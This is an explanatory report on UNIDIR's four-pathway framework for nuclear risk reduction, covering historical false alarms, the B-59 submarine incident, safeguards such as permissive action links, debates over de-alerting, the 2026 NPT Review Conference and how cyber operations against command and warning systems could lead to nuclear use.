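# UNIDIR's framework for reducing nuclear risk and its application to cyber operations and AI

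## What are the framework's four pathways to nuclear use?

Nuclear risk reduction covers measures that make the use of nuclear weapons less likely. It differs from disarmament, which aims to remove the weapons, and from planning for the aftermath of an explosion. In June 2019 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published Wilfred Wan's *Nuclear Risk Reduction: A Framework for Analysis*. Wan groups the ways nuclear weapons could come to be used into four pathways (doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorized and accidental) and matches each with measures that might make it less likely.

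UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN, based in Geneva and funded by governments and foundations. Wan, a political scientist, was a researcher there and had already co-edited UNIDIR's *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (2017) with Borrie and Caughley. The 2019 framework grew out of a diplomatic impasse. Governments widely agreed, notably at meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), that nuclear risk should be reduced, but they disagreed on how. Earlier that year, in *Nuclear Risk Reduction: The State of Ideas* (2019), Wan had collected the proposals in circulation and found that a step one government thinks lowers risk may, in another's view, raise it. For example, supporters of de-alerting, which means lowering the readiness of weapons so that launching them takes longer, expect it to prevent hasty launches. Critics expect it to weaken deterrence and give an adversary more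 reason to strike first. To get around the impasse, Wan began with the events that everyone wants to prevent. The political scientist Joseph Nye had likewise argued in 1984 that efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear war must begin with the likely paths into one.

Nine states possess nuclear weapons, and they held nearly 14,000 when Wan wrote. They justify these weapons mainly as a means of deterrence, which is discouraging an attack by threatening a response so damaging that the attack would not be worthwhile. A state's nuclear doctrine is its policy on when and why it would use the weapons, and its public statements of that policy are part of the threat. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people, procedures and systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces.

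The US system of around 1980 is an example of NC3 in practice. As Podvig (2023) describes in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, satellites and radars fed data to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, which passed its analysis to the Pentagon, to a backup centre in Maryland and to Strategic Air Command in Nebraska. When a signal looked suspicious, duty officers held a conference call. They could raise the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in senior commanders, and then to a Missile Attack Conference, which brought in the president.

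### Why intent is a poor way to sort nuclear use

Analysts have usually divided nuclear use into intentional and inadvertent, and have grouped accidents, mistakes and unauthorized launches as inadvertent. Wan objects that some cases fit neither label. For example, a president might receive a false report of incoming missiles and order retaliation. The order would be deliberate, but it would answer an attack that never took place.

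In 2015, the disarmament group Global Zero used a third category for everything else, but this does not resolve the difficulty. Sico van der Meer came closer in a 2018 policy brief for the Dutch institute Clingendael, which included a category for intended use based on incorrect assumptions. But his list has no category for deliberate use based on correct assumptions. Wan's four categories cover both cases.

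| Pathway | Definition | Wan's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal | Use in line with a state's declared policy, including that policy's ambiguities | Response to a nuclear attack; a threat to the state's existence |
| Escalatory | Use that grows out of an ongoing crisis or conflict | Pre-emptive strike; battlefield use |
| Unauthorized | Use that the state has not sanctioned, by its own personnel or by non-state actors | Rogue domestic actors; nuclear terrorism |
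| Accidental | Use caused by technical or human error | Technical malfunction; response to a false alarm |

The framework defines each pathway by a different criterion: doctrinal use by its fit with policy, escalatory use by the situation, unauthorized use by who approved it, and accidental use by what caused it. A single launch can therefore fit more than one pathway. For example, a president who launches in response to a false alarm may be following doctrine exactly, but Wan lists that case under accidental use. Elsewhere in the same report, Wan says tampering with warning data could cause doctrinal and escalatory use "based on false premises", so the classification of false alarms is not quite settled.

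### Doctrinal use

Most of the nine nuclear-armed states have said something about when they would use nuclear weapons. As of 2019, China and India had declared that they would not use them first, although India kept the option of retaliating with them after a major biological or chemical attack. Russia reserved the right to use them in response to attacks involving weapons of mass destruction, or to conventional aggression that threatened the state's existence.

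Wan's main example is the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department's statement of nuclear policy. The 2010 Review had described the role of nuclear weapons against non-nuclear attack as much diminished, but the 2018 Review gave them a role in deterring "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". It listed examples, such as attacks on civilian infrastructure and on the command and warning systems of nuclear forces, but left the list open. Some readers concluded that a cyberattack might now be enough to bring a nuclear response.

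Governments often keep such wording vague on purpose, because an adversary who does not know where the threshold lies may stay well away from it. The drawback, in Wan's analysis, is that individual leaders must judge in the moment whether someone has crossed the threshold, and they may act on an attack that they only anticipate. Doctrinal use can therefore begin with a misreading of another state's intentions.

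### Escalatory use

Escalatory use is the introduction of nuclear weapons into a crisis or war that is already under way. Wan illustrates it with a crisis that began in February 2019, when a militant group based in Pakistan carried out an attack in Kashmir. Indian aircraft then entered Pakistani airspace, and Pakistan's capture of an Indian pilot led to a tense standoff. Wan's account does not suggest that either side prepared a nuclear weapon, so the episode shows only the early stages of escalation. Further escalation is a worry in South Asia because the two countries' conventional and nuclear capabilities are unequal. Khalid Kidwai, a former head of the body that manages Pakistan's arsenal, once described the country's nuclear forces as a backup to its conventional ones.

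Technology adds to the pressure. Low-yield weapons may look more usable in a limited war. Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Hypersonic glide vehicles manoeuvre towards their targets at very high speed, and both their warhead type and their destination may be unclear until the last moment. Some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack on them meant to hamper a conventional campaign could look like the start of a nuclear one. In all these cases, a state might use nuclear weapons because it overestimated what its opponent was doing.

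### Unauthorized use

During the attempted coup of August 1991, eight members of the Soviet government declared a state of emergency and briefly took power from Mikhail Gorbachev. For about 72 hours, Gorbachev had no contact with the outside world, including the officers of the nuclear watch detail. Loyal military officials allegedly disabled Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase, the portable link to the command system. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff held two more briefcases, which reportedly stopped working once the first disappeared from the network.

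Technical safeguards and the judgement of a few officers kept the plotters from gaining control of the long-range arsenal. A retired colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces later claimed that the shorter-range battlefield weapons had fewer protections. For Wan, the coup shows that the chain of command can break down even in a tightly controlled state. Smaller failures might be enough to cause nuclear use where a government has delegated launch authority in advance and an officer proves unreliable.

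The pathway also includes theft and home-made devices. For nearly a decade before September 2001, Al-Qaida tried to obtain nuclear weapons, and the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted to selling nuclear technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran. There is stronger evidence that groups like Al-Qaida want nuclear weapons than that they could obtain or build them. The Islamic State acquired about 40 kg of low-enriched uranium in Iraq, but a bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The experts Wan cites think a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, is more plausible.

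### Accidental use

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the system reported one US missile launch and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recalls that tensions were high, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov had no time for a systems check and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off a satellite's sensors. Petrov later explained that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles", as quoted in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019). It is uncertain how near the alarm came to causing a launch, because the Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate.

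Wan's American case dates from 9 November 1979, when software simulating a Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning display. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. In a report attached to Odom's memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown reassured President Carter that radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the display, that officers had judged the warning false in less than six minutes, and that no nuclear forces had moved. The National Security Archive later published a less reassuring chronology, in which 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way.

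Wan adds that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told of the apparent launch in 1979 by telephone and was about to call the president when he learned it was a false alarm. The call to Brzezinski probably came during a different false alarm, on 3 June 1980. Kimball, who revised the essay in 2020 after new documents were released, gives that date, and Podvig also connects the call with the 1980 alarm.

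Wan attributes such accidents to tight coupling and complexity. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part passes to others with no slack in which to stop it. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. The June 1980 alarm illustrates tight coupling. To check the circuits, NORAD's computer continually sent the command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. This check introduced a new way for the line to fail, and a faulty chip put 2s into the message at random. The first false readings, on 28 May, vanished within seconds, and none of the centres called a conference. On 3 June Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes bomber crews had orders to board their aircraft and start the engines. Although the sensors showed no attack, it took 33 minutes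 to end the alert completely.

Brown took the 1979 incident as evidence that people and backup sensors catch errors before they spread. The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed, pointing out that the same false alarm might have ended differently during a Soviet missile test or a serious political dispute. Both readings fit the facts of 1979 and 1980. Neither incident happened at the height of a superpower crisis, so neither tested the safeguards under the conditions that worried Sagan.

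### The submarine B-59 and interactive effects

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 did provide such conditions. On 27 October, US ships and aircraft were pursuing B-59, one of four Soviet diesel submarines that had sailed as part of the deployment to Cuba. US forces did not know that each submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. The Soviet commanders had unreliable communications and failing equipment. Savranskaya, in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (2005), thinks these conditions might have led them to consider nuclear use more than once.

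In Wan's version, the US Navy detonated depth charges and hand grenades to signal the submarine to surface, and its captain ordered the nuclear torpedo readied. By some accounts, the captain could not reach the General Staff and decided against firing only after consulting the other officers. This largely matches what Vadim Orlov, who was on board, recalled in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouting "We will die, but we will sink them all", then regaining control, talking to two colleagues and deciding to surface. One of the two was Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff.

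The order of events is different in later testimony published by the National Security Archive (2022). In that account, B-59 had already surfaced, at night, to charge its batteries. Savitsky came up to the conning tower and met searchlights, aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and cannon fire close to the boat. Convinced that war had begun, he called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

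This version also has weaknesses. It draws on a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine, and on crew members who did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did witness it, but in a 1997 public talk he left out the nuclear order and his part in stopping it. The accounts do agree that Savitsky mistook signals for an attack, turned to the nuclear torpedo and did not fire it.

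If Savitsky had fired, the classification would have depended on the launch rules. Wan treats the case as escalatory because the shot would have come out of a confrontation at sea during an international crisis. If a launch needed an order from Moscow, it would have been unauthorized, but Wan notes that this requirement is disputed. The Archive's editors write that the commander was authorized to use his weapons in war. If that authority covered the nuclear torpedo, Savitsky's right to fire depended on whether there was a war, and he was wrong about that. His mistake, the mark of accidental use, was therefore present whatever the rules were. The Americans also erred by choosing their signals without knowing what they might provoke.

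Doctrinal use was also more likely than usual that week. On 22 October President Kennedy had promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if a nuclear missile was launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere. His pledge did not cover a torpedo fired at a destroyer, but it did add to the events that could lead to deliberate retaliation.

Wan calls this kind of overlap "interactive effects", meaning that the conditions behind one pathway can open or widen another. For example, a vague doctrine can contribute to escalation. Many Western analysts came to believe that Russia planned to "escalate to de-escalate", meaning to end a losing war with a limited nuclear strike. Moscow denied it, but the belief alone can make a large Russian exercise look more threatening. Secrecy about how weapons are stored and handled also makes it harder for outsiders to assess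 the risks of both theft and accidents.

Crisis has the widest effect of all, because it can raise the risk on all four pathways at once, even though only escalatory use has crisis in its definition. It shortens the time for decisions and presses leaders to make forceful commitments, as Kennedy did. Forces on high alert are more complex and more tightly coupled, and Sagan found many possible failures in the Cuban missile crisis that nobody had anticipated or fixed. Delegations of authority may also change in ways that the central government does not fully understand.

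### A sorting scheme for regional study

Wan concedes that the categories are not "hard and fast". Some doctrines provide for escalation, and an accidental launch is in a sense always unauthorized. The framework contains no probabilities, and if an analyst estimated a risk for each pathway, adding the four would count a case like B-59 more than once. People who disagree about how dangerous nuclear weapons are overall could all use the four categories, which can't settle that question. In 2017 the French analyst Bruno Tertrais called the belief in a permanently high risk a myth, given that no state has used the weapons in war since 1945. UNIDIR's John Borrie had argued in 2014 that a long run of good outcomes is poor evidence about the next one.

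The pathways are meant to structure the study of particular regions, and UNIDIR restated them for further work in *Nuclear Risk Reduction: Closing Pathways to Use* (2020). For the Baltic region, Wan suggests examining NATO and Russian doctrines, postures and activities against specific scenarios of escalatory use. On the Korean Peninsula, analysts would look for trigger events on the different pathways before choosing any remedy, because the effect of a measure depends on the security concerns of the states involved. Limits on military exercises in the Baltics, for instance, might ease those concerns or make them worse.

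## Which measures does the framework propose, and do states accept them?

Wan proposes a general remedy and two or three objectives for each pathway, with eleven objectives in all. States would reduce doctrinal risk by narrowing the situations in which they would consider nuclear use, and escalatory risk by raising the threshold for use in a crisis. They would counter unauthorized use by denying access to weapons and materials, and accidental use by limiting errors and their effects. Wan took the sample measures from academics, research institutes and governments.

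| Pathway | Objective | Sample measures |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal | Stigmatize use | Statements renouncing use; a ban on use or threats of use |
| Doctrinal | Circumscribe the conditions for use | "Sole purpose" policies; no nuclear response to cyberattack |
| Doctrinal | Clarify doctrine | Exchanges on nuclear policy; stated thresholds |
| Escalatory | Increase predictability | A code of conduct with shared terms; data exchange on weapons |
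| Escalatory | Strengthen nuclear restraint | De-alerting; crisis hotlines |
| Escalatory | Prevent crisis | Advance notice of missile tests; limits on provocative exercises |
| Unauthorized | Enhance safeguarding | A global system to track bomb-usable material; better physical security |
| Unauthorized | Improve assessment and management | Independent domestic oversight; vulnerability assessments |
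| Accidental | Strengthen safety features | Permissive action links; better cyber protection |
| Accidental | Enhance operator control | The two-person rule; dual phenomenology |
| Accidental | Contain the consequences of errors | Data exchange on accidents; crisis training for staff |

A state with a "sole purpose" policy declares that it keeps nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack. The tracking system would have to cover military stocks, since about 83 per cent of the world's highly enriched uranium and plutonium was outside civilian custody in 2019. The public knows little about how governments guard this material.

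### How three of the safeguards work

A permissive action link blocks the arming or launch of a nuclear weapon until someone enters the correct code. The United States developed these devices and apparently helped the Soviet Union, France and Britain with the technology in the 1970s. Cost, design changes and bureaucratic resistance sometimes delayed their installation. The two-person rule prevents anyone from completing a critical operation alone by requiring two authorized people to be present.

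Dual phenomenology applies a similar principle to warnings by requiring two independent sensors of different types to confirm a sign of attack. For example, an infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine, and a ground radar detects the missile in flight. Two satellites of the same design might share a weakness, but the sunlight that triggered the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983 would not have produced a radar track. The rule delays confirmation, because a distant missile has to climb above the radar's horizon before the radar can detect it. It also doesn't catch errors introduced after the sensors have reported. In June 1980 the faulty chip corrupted messages after they had left NORAD, and bomber crews started their engines although no sensor had detected an attack.

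Wan places all three safeguards under accidental use, but two of them also work against unauthorized use. A thief or a rebellious officer without the code cannot fire a weapon that has a working permissive action link, and the two-person rule stops an officer acting alone. Neither would stop a president who has the authority to launch and believes a false report, which is the case dual phenomenology is meant for. Each added safeguard makes the system more complex, and Wan warns that technical components can introduce faults that operators cannot see.

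### What nuclear-armed states have already agreed

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other of planned missile launches, possible accidental detonations and unidentified objects detected by their warning systems. A 1972 agreement set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. After the Cold War they worked together to secure weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union, but those programmes had stopped by the time Wan wrote.

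India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. In 2005 they agreed to notify each other before ballistic missile tests, and in 2007 they added an agreement on nuclear accidents. Wan found little activity outside these two pairs of rivals. Even a modest scheme can stall. The United States and Russia agreed in 1998 to open a joint centre for data on missile launches and reaffirmed the idea several times, but they never put it into operation.

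Most of these agreements improve communication and leave each government free to decide when it would use its weapons. Arms control treaties went further by limiting the forces themselves. The last such treaty between the United States and Russia, New START, expired in 2026.

### De-alerting as a test case

Wan sketches the measures without analysing their pros and cons or unintended consequences, which leaves much undecided about measures such as de-alerting. Supporters of de-alerting have proposed fitting switches that block ignition, placing visible barriers on missile silos, removing guidance systems and storing warheads apart from their missiles. The more demanding versions would lengthen the time needed for a launch from minutes to days or weeks.

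The case for de-alerting rests on that extra time. In 1995 the Russian military mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible incoming missile. Such a mistake is much less dangerous if nobody can launch before the error is discovered. Delay also gives leaders in a crisis time to talk. Storing warheads separately also prevents a rogue missile crew from launching them.

Critics answer that an enemy can destroy a missile during the day it takes to prepare it for launch. An adversary might therefore be tempted to strike first, and the threat of retaliation would lose credibility. De-alerting might also make a crisis more dangerous, because a government that began putting warheads back on its missiles would appear to be preparing an attack, and its opponent would have a reason to rearm its own missiles faster.

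Much of this dispute is about whether a state's forces could survive a first strike. A government with enough warheads on submarines at sea loses little by waiting, but one that expects to lose most of its arsenal has a reason to keep its missiles ready. Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024), in *Nuclear Risks*, describe a 2023 retreat in Montreux, Switzerland, for experts from the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognizes (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Russian specialists there listed a disarming strike, perhaps combining nuclear and conventional weapons, among Moscow's three main concerns. Fear of such a strike could push a state towards launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. One counter-argument at the retreat was that nobody could hide the preparations for so large a strike. A government that doubts this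 will probably reject de-alerting, even if it agrees with the measure's supporters about false alarms.

The official record shows a similar division. *Nuclear Risk Reduction: An Illustrative Compendium* (Opatowski, 2026) collects states' proposals from the decade to 2024. Non-nuclear states often call for de-alerting and an end to launch on warning. In 2023, 122 of the UN's 193 members, including India, voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting de-alerting. China and the United Kingdom have also acknowledged that de-alerting can give leaders more time.

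However, the P5 mention de-targeting more often than any other operational measure. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed not to aim their ballistic missiles at each other, so that a missile launched by accident would land in the ocean. Governments give up much less by de-targeting than by de-alerting, because their forces stay as ready as before.

### Clear thresholds or useful ambiguity

Wan's proposals for clearer doctrine meet similar resistance. When a threshold is clear, a leader has less room to improvise in a crisis, and an adversary knows which acts to avoid but also which are safe. At Montreux, French experts defended ambiguity, arguing that an opponent could find a way around a firm red line.

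States may also doubt a clear promise. The British experts said many people in their policy community do not find no-first-use pledges credible, and suggested China might not keep its own if circumstances changed. One American suggested Washington could instead rule out disarming strikes against China and Russia. A Russian participant asked what exactly this would exclude.

Wan's proposals let states keep some ambiguity about when they would use nuclear weapons. Meetings between defence officials, for example, can correct a misreading of another state's doctrine without requiring either state to commit publicly to a threshold for nuclear use. States can accept such meetings more easily than a no-first-use pledge, but the meetings leave individual leaders with most of the discretion that made doctrinal use a concern.

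### Objections to risk reduction as a whole

Egypt, Iran and South Africa object to the whole approach, warning that risk reduction could distract from disarmament or replace it. They have some reason for concern, because nuclear-armed states often cite better safety and reliability when they describe their modernization programmes. Wan concedes that modernization may make accidents less likely while making the weapons more usable in war. Supporters reply that risk reduction is a separate task, and that success in it could improve the conditions for disarmament talks. This is plausible, but a government could still offer a hotline in place of the reductions it has promised.

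Another objection is that advocates exaggerate the danger. Tertrais argued this from the record since 1945, and Borrie disputed it. If the chance of nuclear use were a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of eighty years without it would be 45 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would be below 2 per cent. Eighty years without nuclear use is therefore evidence against a very high constant risk, but it is compatible with one that most people would find alarming. It is also a poor guide to the future if the risk is changing. Wan allows that good management may explain the record and argues that new technology will require that management to change.

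A third objection is that hostile governments will not cooperate. Wan points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on measures against accidents even during the Cold War.

### How UNIDIR used the pathways

*Closing Pathways to Use* (UNIDIR, 2020), edited by Wan, was the first collection of regional studies to follow from the framework. It has chapters on four regions, great-power competition and technology. The chapter on Northeast Asia gives a hypothetical scenario for each of the four pathways: a counter-proliferation conflict, deliberate escalation, regime collapse and a missile malfunction. It then proposes ways to manage each risk.

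The other regional chapters are not organized by pathway, even though the volume is built around the framework. The Southern Asia chapter deals with the lack of trust between India and Pakistan and the different approaches of India and China. The Middle East chapter begins with the secrecy around the region's only nuclear arsenal, and the Euro-Atlantic chapter covers differences in how states perceive and manipulate risk.

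The organizers of the Montreux retreat also used Wan's four categories, but to focus a discussion comparing how the P5 perceive nuclear risk. Over two days, 14 senior non-governmental experts, some of them former officials, talked about the risks as their countries see them. The organizers promised not to attribute remarks to individuals. The results are informed opinion about national views, since the group was small and no one in it spoke for a government.

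Baklitskiy and Opatowski found that the Chinese, Russian and American experts worried most about specific actions by other states, while the French and British experts worried more about the decay of the nuclear order. Only the British concerns fell clearly under all four pathways. The French experts' main concern was deliberate escalation based on misperception, which combines a decision to escalate with a mistake. The American experts worried more about limited strikes meant to make the United States back down than about a massive attack.

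The Russian and Chinese lists both included the spread of nuclear weapons or technology, and the Chinese experts mentioned the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Wan's pathways start from the use of a weapon, so they cover a new nuclear-armed state only indirectly, as another actor that might use one.

One participant observed that inadvertent escalation, in which a crisis turns nuclear through misunderstanding or miscalculation, has come to dominate official discussions. Baklitskiy and Opatowski say this is because the topic fits how nuclear-weapon states see the world, and because governments can address it with familiar tools, such as hotlines and military contacts, without giving up strategic ambiguity or changing their arsenals. The attention it receives therefore partly reflects how easy it is to discuss, and does not show that it is the most likely route to nuclear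 use. The participants were increasingly worried about intentional use. They broadly agreed that the political deadlock limited what anyone could achieve on either risk.

### Sorting by measure instead of by pathway

The 2026 compendium covers more than 100 official documents from between the 2015 NPT Review Conference and a preparatory meeting in 2024. In it, Opatowski stopped organizing proposals by pathway and sorted them into eight categories: arms control and disarmament, multilateral commitments (such as the NPT), crisis management, transparency, doctrine, operational steps (such as de-alerting), technology, and research and education. The change was smaller than it looks, because Wan had already regrouped the proposals by type of measure in an appendix to the 2019 report.

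Sorting by measure is convenient for diplomats, who negotiate over measures and can look up a proposal to see which states have supported it. A hotline needs only one entry, although it may help on several pathways. The scheme also accommodates governments that define risk reduction very broadly. For some non-nuclear states, the main measures are nuclear-weapon-free zones and promises by nuclear-armed states not to attack states that have no nuclear weapons.

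The new scheme no longer links each measure to the event it should prevent. The compendium classes both de-targeting and de-alerting as operational measures, but only de-alerting gives a leader more time to discover a false alarm. Gaps are also harder to see. A reader can use Wan's tables to check whether anyone has a good answer to the theft of a weapon, whereas the compendium spreads the relevant proposals across several headings. The compendium records how often states raise an idea but does not evaluate it. Opatowski cautions that several proposals on one topic do not amount to agreement, since states may want different versions. For example, transparency is among the most popular topics with all groups, but they disagree about what should be transparent.

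### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

The NPT has 191 parties. It requires the non-nuclear states to forgo nuclear weapons and the P5 to pursue disarmament, and its members normally meet every five years to review progress. The draft final document of the 2022 review conference contained several risk reduction measures. The draft failed because Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, not because of these measures.

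The next conference, held in New York in April and May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) attribute the breakdown largely to a paragraph saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it and Iran refused it. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward for adoption.

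The drafts still show what states were prepared to consider. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last version kept the principle that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It covered crisis communications, contacts between armed forces and voluntary steps against miscalculation more fully than the first draft had. Negotiators had removed references to no first use, a successor to New START and human control over nuclear weapons. They had also cut a passage on the mixing, or entanglement, of conventional and nuclear forces and on interference with command and control.

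Most of the measures that remained serve Wan's objectives for the escalatory pathway, while many of those removed would have constrained doctrine or forces. The P5 were partly responsible for this. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five states, despite their quarrels, cooperated to remove passages that would have committed them to specific steps.

The wording on risk reduction also changed. Early drafts presented it as a step towards eliminating nuclear weapons, but the final draft referred to "strategic risk reduction" (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) objected that this would let the nuclear-weapon states attach more conditions to disarmament. This objection repeated the older complaint that risk reduction serves as a substitute for disarmament.

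The P5 could not agree on talks among themselves either. The United States, France and the United Kingdom called for all five to discuss strategic stability and adopt concrete risk reduction measures. China had already rejected an American proposal for such talks, saying it had "no interest in them" and calling the proposal an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal.

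## How could a cyber operation lead to nuclear use?

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage someone else's systems. It could raise nuclear risk directly, by affecting nuclear forces or the systems that support them, or indirectly, by changing the wider conflict and the decisions made in it. These two routes are hard to separate because many of the satellites, radars and networks that serve nuclear forces also serve conventional ones.

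### How entanglement leads to misreading

Analysts call this mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear systems entanglement. UNIDIR draws on *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Acton warned that vulnerabilities in American, Chinese and Russian command systems raised the risk of unintended nuclear war.

*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives the example of US early-warning satellites, which watch for nuclear missiles but also trigger defences against conventional ones. In a conventional war, China might attack the satellites so that its regional missiles could get past those defences. The United States could think that China was trying to disable the defences that protect the US homeland against a limited nuclear strike, and wrongly conclude that such a strike was coming. The paper calls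 this "misinterpreted warning".

The same attack could also make US leaders worry about losing the ability to limit damage if a war turned nuclear. The United States would try to do this by attacking the enemy's nuclear forces and intercepting missiles in flight, which would require sophisticated sensors and communications, for example to find mobile missiles. If it began to lose these systems, its leaders might feel they had to act while they still could, even if they did not expect a nuclear attack soon. Acton and colleagues describe this as the closing of a "damage-limitation window".

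Russia and China both fear a disarming strike, including one with conventional weapons, and worry that US defences could intercept any missiles that survived. Russian radars that warn of incoming missiles also track objects in space, so the United States might strike the radars to protect its satellites. Russia could see this as the start of a disarming strike. It might then disperse its mobile missiles or put bombers on alert, and the United States could mistake these precautions for preparations to strike first.

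Cyber operations make intentions harder to read, because code written only to collect intelligence can look like a weapon. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), Acton adds that a state that fears such operations could feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them, regardless of how well the operations would work.

Kroenig and Massa dispute this reasoning in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* They call "use it or lose it" a false logic and point out that states have often used dual-capable systems without starting a nuclear war. They have a good case that a government would not fire its weapons merely to avoid losing them, since this would invite the retaliation it fears. Their objection is weaker against misinterpreted warning, which begins with a false belief that a nuclear attack is already coming. The historical record is also a limited test,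 because the United States, Russia and China have never fought a war in which one of them attacked another's warning satellites.

### Cyber in the 2019 framework and Borrie's two scenarios

In the 2019 framework, which UNIDIR reprinted in 2020, Wan discussed cyberattack mainly under accidental use but noted that false data could also lead to doctrinal or escalatory use. An attacker might no longer need physical access to a weapon to detonate it. A third party might provoke two nuclear-armed states into fighting each other, which Cold War strategists called catalytic nuclear war. In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat and answered on Twitter with a threat against Israel. Israel's defence ministry replied that the quotation in the story was false, which calmed the situation.

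Cyberattack fits awkwardly under accidental use, because the victim's launch might be a mistake but the attack that led to it would be deliberate. Wan's remedies also fall under other pathways: a promise not to answer cyberattack with nuclear weapons is under the doctrinal pathway, and a ban on cyber interference with NC3 is under the escalatory one.

John Borrie's chapter in the 2020 volume describes two scenarios. In the first, an intruder interferes with early warning, NC3 or the systems that help leaders decide, or merely makes the target fear that this has happened. Either could make the target's leaders stop trusting their own nuclear forces and, in an extreme case, feel pressed to use them before losing them.

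In the other scenario, an attacker disables infrastructure that the population depends on. Borrie's example is WannaCry, the malicious software that partly disabled British hospitals in 2017. He also cites 2019 reports that the United States and Russia had planted software in each other's electric utilities that might be able to disrupt the power grid. Such an attack could lead to nuclear use because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to "non-nuclear strategic attacks", an open-ended category.

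The evidence so far suggests that the threshold for a nuclear response to such attacks is high. Britain, a nuclear-armed state, publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry, and the reported intrusions into the power grids did not lead to war. But neither case involved a long national blackout or mass casualties, either of which might lead a leader to consider using nuclear weapons.

### How the 2021 study traces the risk

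*The Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Wan, Kastelic and Krabill, 2021) examined the policies of the nine nuclear-armed states to identify which cyber operations might lead each to consider a nuclear response. Most earlier work had described such dangers in the abstract. The study relied on public documents, and on journal articles and other secondary sources where official texts were missing. North Korea, for instance, had published no cyber doctrine, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The paper also notes that governments write doctrines partly as signals to others. Its method can therefore show which responses a policy allows, but not what a leader would do.

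The argument starts from deterrence, which depends on the ability to retaliate. A state is therefore likely to treat a threat to that ability as the most serious kind of cyber operation. Missile submarines are important to this ability for the P5 and India because they are hard for an enemy to find. Mobile land-based missiles serve a similar purpose. An operation that revealed the location of either, or cut them off from their orders, would weaken the state's deterrent. A state with several kinds of nuclear forces could withstand the loss of one more easily than a state with a small, uniform arsenal.

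The study gives several examples of intruders getting close to such systems. In the 1990s, US testers gained access to the system that broadcasts launch orders to Trident submarines. Intruders have penetrated a classified Indian satellite channel. Others reached Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on US nuclear weapons, through the software supplier SolarWinds, although officials reported no known impact. In 2021, attackers targeted a Russian submarine contractor with malicious software, apparently without success. These cases show that systems and organizations connected to nuclear forces are open to intrusion, but not that an outsider has ever been able to stop or cause a launch.

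The authors then turn to the wording of nuclear doctrines. The table gives the position in November 2021.

| State | Declared policy | Room for a nuclear response to a cyber operation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May respond to significant non-nuclear strategic attacks, including on infrastructure or NC3 | Yes; the 2018 Review lists cyber among non-nuclear strategic threats |
| Russia | May respond to attacks on critical state or military sites that would undermine its nuclear response | Yes, because the form of attack is open |
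| France | Use only in extreme circumstances of self-defence; deters aggression against vital interests in any form | Yes, through ambiguity |
| United Kingdom | Use only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including defence of NATO allies | Yes, through ambiguity |
| China | No first use in any circumstances | None on paper |
| India | No first use, with an exception for major biological or chemical attack | None on paper |
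| Pakistan | Deterrence against "all forms of aggression" | Yes, through broad wording |
| North Korea | To repel invasion or attack by a hostile nuclear-armed state | Yes, through vague wording |
| Israel | None published | Unknown |

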